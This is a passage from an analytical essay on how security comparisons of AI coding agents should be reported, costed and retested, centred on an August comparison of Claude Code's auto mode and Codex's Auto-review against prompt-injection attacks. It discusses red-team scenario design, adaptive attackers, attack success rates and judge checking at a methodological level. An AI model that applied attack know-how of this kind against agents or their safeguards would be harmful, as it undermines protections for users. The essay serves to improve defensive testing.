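| 8. Uncertainty | No | Percentages without intervals |
| 9. Source of attacks | Yes | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7, held out from Anthropic and new to every model tested |
| 10. Attacker's effort | No | Only that the attacks "were optimized" |
| 11. Positive control | Partly | Results with each product's safeguards off, but no success rate against Opus 4.7 |
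| 12. Utility | No | Productivity figures from customers, but none from these runs |
| 13. Plan | No | Nothing |
| 14. Funding and control | Partly | That Anthropic commissioned the test, but not the terms for publication |
| 15. Withheld evidence | No | Nothing |

The post fully meets one item, partly meets six and misses eight. Counting a partial answer as half gives 4 out of 15, or 27%. Trial reports from before 1990, which also had no checklist to follow, included the same share of CONSORT items, but the two lists are too different for the match to mean much. The total is a poor measure of how far to trust the result, because missing information about the judge matters more than a missing note on test awareness.

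Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing some facts that weakened its own case, such as OpenAI's newer version of Auto-review and the missing browser safeguards. It also described its study of paid testers in more detail than its comparison with Codex. The post explains that the testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and that they worked in an artificial environment instead of on their own projects.

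Anthropic and Trajectory Labs could probably still fill most of the gaps from existing records, starting with the counts for each scenario. But if they did not write a plan before the test, they cannot supply one now.

### Who could enforce it

A journal can refuse to publish a paper until the authors supply what is missing. Anthropic published the August comparison on its own website, where no journal editor could require that. At least some enforcement for agent comparisons therefore has to come from outside journals.

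Conferences can enforce reporting checklists for research papers, as journals do for trials. Some large machine-learning conferences already require authors to complete a checklist, and could add questions about judge errors and attacker effort. Peer review without such questions has not produced consistent methods. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents that do security work and found that their assessment protocols were often incomparable. Conference rules would not apply to product announcements, but companies that publish research would have to collect the same information for their papers.

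Buyers have more direct power over vendors. A bank or government department could refuse to consider any security claim that lacks a completed checklist and write that condition into its tenders. Anthropic already treats large customers differently. In August it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers to give their administrators time to review the change. Individual developers lack that leverage, and they benefit from a large customer's demands only if the vendor publishes its answers. A buyer should therefore ask for a public report, with a confidential annex if necessary.

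**Standards bodies** can write the text that buyers cite. NIST has the expertise, and industry-led standards are among the priorities of its AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to ExecutiveGov. But its guidance is voluntary, so someone else would have to demand compliance. An industry body like AMTSO could also check reports and publish a list of those that comply, but it would need enough non-vendor members to be credible.

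**Regulators** can demand evidence that companies would not volunteer. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. That chapter covers serious risks from powerful models, not advertising. The public may also never see the evidence shown to a regulator. Srinivasan and colleagues found that trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration reported slightly fewer CONSORT items than other trials (61% versus 67%).

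Under US **consumer law**, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertiser says that tests prove something, it must have tests that do. In other cases, the evidence required depends partly on the harm a false claim could cause, the cost of gathering evidence, and what experts in the field consider adequate. An accepted checklist would help show what those experts expect. The rule also covers implied claims, so a literally true statement about 720 failed attacks could still mislead if consumers took it to mean that no attack would work.

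This rule requires companies to hold evidence but not to publish it, and the Commission can pursue only a few cases. Strict enforcement might also lead vendors to replace numbers with vague praise such as "industry-leading security", which is harder to challenge. Consumer law is therefore more useful for challenging false checklist answers than for getting vendors to complete a checklist. Large buyers seem better placed to start requiring checklists, because they can act without new legislation and can reject vague claims as well as false ones.

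### Box-ticking

Even when someone enforces a checklist, authors may tick every box without making the report clearer. A vendor that had read only five transcripts could answer "yes" when asked whether it had validated the judge. It could also learn which phrases satisfy a checker and copy them into every report.

Automated checking does not easily solve this. In *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, three models checked the same 20 trial reports and gave average scores of 80.8%, 64.4% and 54.7%. Newer models may agree more closely, but some of the difference could come from checklist items that are open to interpretation.

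Blanco and colleagues' trial suggests that it is better to have an expert check each completed checklist against the manuscript. Every manuscript in the trial already came with a completed CONSORT checklist, yet before peer review the manuscripts adequately reported fewer than five of the eight core items on average. Reporting improved when an expert used the checklist to find the relevant passages, read them, and asked for the missing details.

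Agent testers can make checklist answers easier to verify by giving numbers and page references instead of "yes". It is hard to write "The judge missed 4 of 60 successful attacks against configuration A and 15 of 60 against configuration B" without having measured the judge's errors, and an invented figure would be a false statement that an auditor could check against the records.

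## What the requirements cost and how fast teams must move

Coding agents change every few days, while drugs stay the same for decades, so agent developers could reasonably object that a 15-item checklist takes too long to complete.

### The case for speed

Claude Code v2.1.205, the version in the August comparison, came out in the week of 6 July 2026. Anthropic's weekly release summaries (2026) list versions up to v2.1.212 by 17 July and v2.1.224 by 7 August, the day it published the results. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), a 14 July update made Claude Sonnet 5 the default classifier model in auto mode, the safeguard under test, and hardened one of the agent's tools against indirect prompt injection. The auto mode that readers could install in August therefore probably differed from the one that Trajectory Labs tested.

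Codex changes just as quickly. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.145.0-alpha.1* (2026) shows that version 0.144.0 was out by 9 July. Vaughan recorded that OpenAI released 0.146.1 on 5 August and 0.147.0 two days later. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists 0.169.1 on 18 November. If OpenAI skipped no numbers, it released a new numbered version about every five days after the comparison appeared.

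New models arrive less often but matter more. Claude Opus 4.7, the model used to develop the August attacks, came out in mid-April, followed by Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Opus 5 on 24 July. A three-month test of Opus 4.7 that began on its release would have finished after Opus 4.8 had replaced it and about a week before Opus 5 arrived.

Waiting for a test can also harm users. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypassPermissions mode, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode had cut the success rate of browser attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%. If Anthropic had withheld auto mode until an outside team finished a perfect test, many of these users would have worked without protection in the meantime.

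This is a strong argument for releasing safeguards quickly, but a weaker one for publishing comparisons quickly. Anthropic could have made auto mode the default on 14 August without saying anything about Codex. A reporting standard applies to the claim, which can follow a few weeks after the release.

Developers might reply, sometimes correctly, that users need evidence to persuade them to adopt a safeguard, and that an imperfect figure in August helps them more than a careful one in November. But frequent releases make the checklist's version and date items more important, because readers need both to tell whether a figure still applies. Reporting them takes almost no time.

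### What is nearly free

A tester already has the software versions, settings, dates, funding terms and number of successes in each scenario. Publishing them takes an hour or two. A confidence interval takes a few minutes to calculate, and a hash takes seconds. Kaur similarly notes that completing a reporting template mostly means publishing what the laboratory already knows.

Companies often leave out even these facts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how closely repeated runs agreed.

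Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model has such an omission. It states that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, although Anthropic could have included the count with no extra work.

### A budget for a full comparison

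The cost of an agent run varies with the model and the task. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a project that tests agents on shared tasks, paid about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives average costs per task of $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes this measure, divides the cost of its whole test suite by the number of tasks. For coding agents, Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* reports more than $4 per task for the leading products and less than 50 cents for some others.

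The figure is similar at newer prices. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million tokens (word fragments) read and $40 per million written. An attempt that reads 150,000 tokens and writes 20,000 would cost $2.

The table estimates the cost of the sample registration set out earlier, which compares two agents on 240 scenarios with ten attempts each. The estimate uses $2 per run and assumes $75 an hour for staff, $150 an hour for expert attackers, and four hours of work per scenario, the average for Chen and colleagues' attack tasks. That average includes building the simulated environments, so a tester who already has them would pay less.

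| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 4,800 attempts | $9,600 |
| Ordinary tasks without an attack | 480 runs | $1,000 |
| Positive control | 240 runs against a configuration known to be vulnerable | $500 |
| Writing scenarios | 340 scenarios (300 to draw from and 40 for the adaptive attacker) | $102,000 |
| Automated adaptive attacker | 4,000 attempts, and as much again for the attacking model | $16,000 |
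| Expert attackers (an addition to the plan) | Five people for a 40-hour week on each agent | $60,000 |
| Checking the judge | Two people read 760 records at five minutes each | $9,500 |
| Plan, analysis and report | 40 hours | $3,000 |
| **Total** | | **about $202,000** |

Writing the scenarios accounts for half of the budget, the expert attackers for 30%, and the main runs for only 5%. The budget leaves out computers and storage, as do the published costs in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents. Technical failures could also raise the total. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of the leaderboard's runs on two benchmarks. If 40% of the main runs failed and the tester repeated them until they worked, their cost would rise to $16,000.

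A public contest can attract human attackers for less money. The Arena's $40,000 prize pool was about 15 cents per attempt, or $4.63 per successful attack, because most participants win little or nothing. These figures exclude the organisers' staff and model costs. Contestants choose their own targets, so a tester who wants equal effort against each product usually has to pay people by the hour.

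Comparing low success rates takes much more testing. With ten attempts per scenario and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the amount of testing grows as follows.

| True success rates | Scenarios | Cost of runs for both agents | Cost of writing scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 240 | $9,600 | $72,000 |
| 2% and 1% | 1,280 | $51,200 | $384,000 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 12,900 | $516,000 | $3.9 million |

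A vendor may be unable to afford the testing needed to prove that its attack success rate fell from 0.2% to 0.1%. In that case, it should report an upper limit for the rate and not claim the improvement.

These prices also help a tester decide how often to repeat each scenario. If writing a scenario costs *C*, running it once against both agents costs *c*, and ρ is the correlation between repeated runs, the cheapest number of runs per scenario is about

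√((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ).

With C = $300, c = $4 and ρ = 0.5, this gives 8.7 attempts, so the ten that Trajectory Labs made were close to the best value for money.

Sharing scenarios would save more than any change to the number of runs. Hugging Face makes a similar point about sharing results, noting that companies, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests. If one team publishes detailed records, the next can spend its money on new tests. Security testers can share less freely because a widely shared attack set doesn't stay secret for long, but a trusted institution could use the same scenarios to test several products at once.

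Writing scenarios also takes most of the time. Eight people would need about four weeks to write 340 scenarios. Expert attackers would need two weeks, and the readers just over a week and a half. The runs can finish overnight because agents can run in parallel on hundreds of machines, as the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* showed. At ten minutes per attempt, 100 machines would complete the main runs in eight hours. A first comparison would therefore take about eight weeks, and a later one, with scenarios already written, would take about three and a half.

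### Stopping a test early

A tester in a hurry who keeps checking the results and stops once they seem clear is more likely to report a false positive, as simulations by Simmons and colleagues showed. If two agents are equally secure and the tester checks for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14%.

Drug trials have dealt with this problem for decades through interim analyses, which are planned looks at the data with stricter thresholds. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, a p-value threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. O'Brien and Fleming's method makes stopping at the first look very hard (p must be below about 0.00001), then relaxes the threshold to 0.041 by the last look.

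Each method needs a larger maximum sample to keep 80% power. For the 240-scenario test, the maximum rises to 295 scenarios with Pocock's method and 247 with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's method lets the test stop sooner when the difference is large. In many clinical trials, a committee independent of the sponsor sees the interim results. Agent tests could do the same so that the vendor cannot react to early figures.

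*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to results from 206 models that interpret images and text. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points cut testing by 80%. This saving would not carry over to most security tests, because a margin of 2.5 points is too wide to distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 3% one. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, also warns that distinguishing models with similar scores may take almost the full benchmark.

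Arviv and colleagues describe other reasons to stop, which testers can write into their plans. One is futility, when the results so far make a useful difference unlikely. Another is equivalence, when any remaining difference is too small to matter.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that updates its conclusion after every observation. Suppose a tester wants to know whether attacks on an agent succeed 5% or 1% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of error either way. The tester starts with a score of 1. After each attempt, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of that result at a 1% success rate divided by its probability at a 5% success rate.

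- After a failed attack, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042.
- After a successful attack, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
- Stop and choose the 1% rate if the score reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19.
- Stop and choose the 5% rate if the score falls to 1/19.

If no attack succeeds, the score reaches 19 after 72 attempts, because 1.042 must be multiplied by itself *n* times where

n = ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.95) = 71.4.

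One success raises the number of attempts needed to choose the lower rate to 112, and two raise it to 152. But two successes within the first eight attempts are enough to choose the 5% rate. A fixed sample with the same error rates needs about 170 attempts by the usual approximation, or 181 by exact calculation.

Wald's approximation gives an average test length of about 107 attempts if the true rate is 1% and 64 if it is 5%. The test takes longest when the true rate is between these, near 2.5%, and can then require more attempts than the fixed sample. The plan should set a maximum number of attempts, and the tester should recalculate the error rates for that limit.

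For Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, one attempt at each of Trajectory Labs' 72 scenarios would have been just enough to stop testing, assuming the scenarios are independent. Seventy-two attempts at only eight scenarios would not have been enough, since repeated runs of one scenario tend to give the same result. Choosing 1% over 5% also does not prove that the rate is 1%, since the upper 95% limit after 72 clean attempts is still about 4%.

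Stopping early saves little money because runs are cheap once the scenarios exist. The bigger benefit is that the tester can use the remaining scenarios, which the vendor has never seen, on the next version.

### Tests that allow constant checking

Companies that test two versions of a web page on live visitors have a harder problem, because their staff watch the results all day and may stop the test at any moment. Always-valid inference allows this without requiring them to schedule their checks in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), a paper on testing language models, explains that these methods remain valid whenever the analyst chooses to stop, while ordinary confidence intervals may not.

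In a simple version, a tester checking the claim that agent A is more secure than agent B starts with a score of 1 and ignores every scenario in which attacks succeed equally often against both. If B does worse in a scenario, the tester multiplies the score by 1.6, and if A does worse, by 0.4. If the agents are equally secure, both outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it.

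Seven scenarios in a row against B would bring the score to 27 and support the claim. A version of the test that could favour either agent would need eight in a row, compared with six for the ordinary sign test. Being able to check the results at any time would therefore have required two more scenarios in the August comparison, if Codex's 42 successes came from enough different scenarios.

Sequential methods still depend on how the tester runs the test. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes a Bayesian method for ending language model evaluations, warns that the stopping decision can be invalid if testers choose items according to earlier results or if the model changes during the test. Both could easily happen with agents. Testers should put the scenarios in random order, alternate between the two products, and start again if either vendor changes its model or safeguards. Unlike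 p-values, Bayesian estimates do not need a correction for early stopping, but they don't guarantee a 5% false positive rate, so a report should state which guarantee it offers.

### Testing many versions under one plan

Medical researchers also handle rapid change with platform trials, in which they write one plan and then add or drop treatments as the trial continues. The British RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments enrolled its first patient in March 2020. In June, its researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or ventilators. They later added other treatments without setting up a new organisation or writing a new plan.

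An agent platform would keep the threat model, judge, analysis and supply of scenarios ready, and test each new configuration soon after its release. Adding a third agent to the comparison priced above would cost about $18,000 for runs, reading and the automated attacker, plus $30,000 for a week of expert attacks. The total is about a quarter of the cost of the two-agent test.

Comparing scores from different months would need care because attacks improve over time. If agent A scores 2% in July and agent B scores 4% in November, B may only have faced better attackers. In a medical platform trial, patients who joined early may similarly differ from those who joined later, so researchers often compare a new treatment only with patients enrolled at the same time. The tester should run the current versions of both agents together, and can rerun an older configuration to measure how much harder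 the test has become.

Maintaining a platform costs money even when nothing new is being tested. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) has paused adding new models, according to its website. Hugging Face says the team is working on reliability instead, and estimates that repeating each of the original runs eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

### Three tiers

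Few decisions justify a $202,000 test, and Kaur's rule requires fewer trials when less is at stake. In the earlier example comparing harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the tester needed 915 clean trials because releasing the worse system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If it were only twice as bad, 138 clean trials would be enough.

A reporting standard could divide claims into three tiers, using the item numbers from the draft checklist.

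| Use of the result | Checklist items | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An internal engineering choice | Items 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7, kept in the team's own log | The team can reverse a mistake quickly, but needs the claim, configurations, success rule, exclusions and counts to reuse the result |
| A public claim that one product is more secure than another | All 15, although items 6 (test awareness) and 11 (positive control) may say "not measured" | Readers cannot question the tester, and the rival needs enough detail to respond |
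| A claim that buyers or regulators rely on | All 15 with measurements, plus a registered plan, equal adaptive attacks on each agent and an outside check of the records | Many people may be harmed before anyone notices an error |

An engineering team choosing between two versions of a classifier might accept a 20% chance of a false positive, because it can test again tomorrow. It should still keep the attacks it studies separate from a held-out set for the final check. Anthropic and Apollo Research did this within a two-week pilot, so it can fit a fast release schedule.

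The middle tier would have added little to the cost of the August comparison. Two people could have read all 42 successful attacks on Codex in Auto-review, plus 200 failed attacks on each of Codex and Opus 5, in about 74 hours of work. Running the 72 ordinary tasks once on each agent would have cost about $300. At the prices above, the total would have been about $5,800.

The top tier requires adaptive attacks because a determined criminal will not use only attacks written for someone else's model. It also requires the outside check because a regulator or bank that relies on a false figure may expose thousands of people to the same weakness. A buyer with less at stake can accept a middle-tier result if the report clearly states its tier.

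A report that an attack is possible, such as Johann Rehberger's, should fall outside this scale, because requiring 240 scenarios would only delay a warning. It should still identify the configuration, define success, give the number of attempts and disclose any funding.

### Expiry dates and retesting

A comparison should have an expiry date, after which the vendor stops using it in advertising or labels it as historical. Ninety days is a reasonable maximum, which matches the quarterly updates that Dziemian and colleagues plan for the Arena because fixed security tests go out of date. The comparison should expire sooner if either product changes in a way that could affect the result.

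Not every update requires a new test. On 21 July, Claude Code began autocompleting emoji names, which is unlikely to affect its resistance to attack. The following rules would separate such updates from more serious ones.

| Change to either product | What the tester does |
|---|---|
| Appearance, speed or a bug unrelated to tools and permissions | Records the new version and keeps the result |
| System prompt, tools, permissions or safeguards | Runs a short retest, such as Wald's test, before anyone repeats the claim |
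| New model for the agent or its classifier | Repeats the full comparison, including adaptive attacks |
| No known change for 90 days | Runs a short retest with new attacks |

Under these rules, the August comparison would have needed updating before publication, because Anthropic knew OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. Running the 72 scenarios once against that version would have cost about $110 at GPT-5.6 Sol's average price per task. If OpenAI had fixed nothing, there would have been at most about a 1% chance that every attack failed. A day's work could therefore have shown whether the update had completely removed the weakness, though measuring a partial improvement would have taken more runs.

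Outsiders can't always tell which rule applies. The whole changelog entry for Claude Code on 25 July reads "Bug fixes and reliability improvements", and changes on a vendor's servers may not appear at all. Vendors should therefore have to declare any change to a model or safeguard while they use a comparison in their marketing. Occasional surprise retests would give them a reason to declare changes honestly.

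Frequent retests produce false alarms. If a tester checks an unchanged agent every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. One bad retest should therefore lead to a larger test before anyone announces that the product has become less secure. Reusing scenarios also gives the vendor more chances to study them. Writing 72 new ones would cost about $21,600 at the rate above, which is another reason to save the scenarios left over when a test stops early.

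Since June, companies that manage Claude Code centrally have been able to require an approved range of versions, so a bank could keep its staff on the version it tested. But the bank would then miss later security fixes, such as the one on 14 July, and the parts that run on Anthropic's servers could still change. Briefly retesting and then updating is usually safer than staying on an old version for months.

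### Objections to the tiers

Vendors may try to place their claims in the easiest tier. A company could describe a comparison as internal and then let an employee post the figure online, or publish a middle-tier result knowing that large customers will rely on it. The tier should depend on how people use the result, whatever the vendor calls it. Once a company uses a figure to persuade anyone outside the company, the public rules apply. Buyers can protect themselves by naming the required tier in their contracts. Some vendors will still evade the rules, but a single strict standard would give them even more reason to avoid numbers.

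Strict rules also favour companies with money. Hugging Face warns that money already limits academic groups, government institutes and journalists before technical ability does. It estimates that running six models three times each on PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, would cost more than $150,000. A start-up with an unusually secure agent might never be able to pay for the top tier.

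Pooling money would help, because testing each extra product costs much less than testing the first two. A group of buyers could pay for the scenarios and for including small vendors. Small vendors could also publish middle-tier results, with wide confidence intervals if they can afford only a few scenarios. The top tier would still be expensive, and some buyers would choose the large company that had already paid for it.

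Researchers with small studies may stay silent if readers treat every missing item as a failure. The checklist should present "not measured" and "we tested only 20 scenarios" as acceptable answers. A small study can reveal an attack, cast doubt on a vendor's figure or supply data for a later analysis. These researchers need to meet the public standard only when they claim that one product is generally more secure than another, and a company with a large advertising budget should have to meet it for the same claim.
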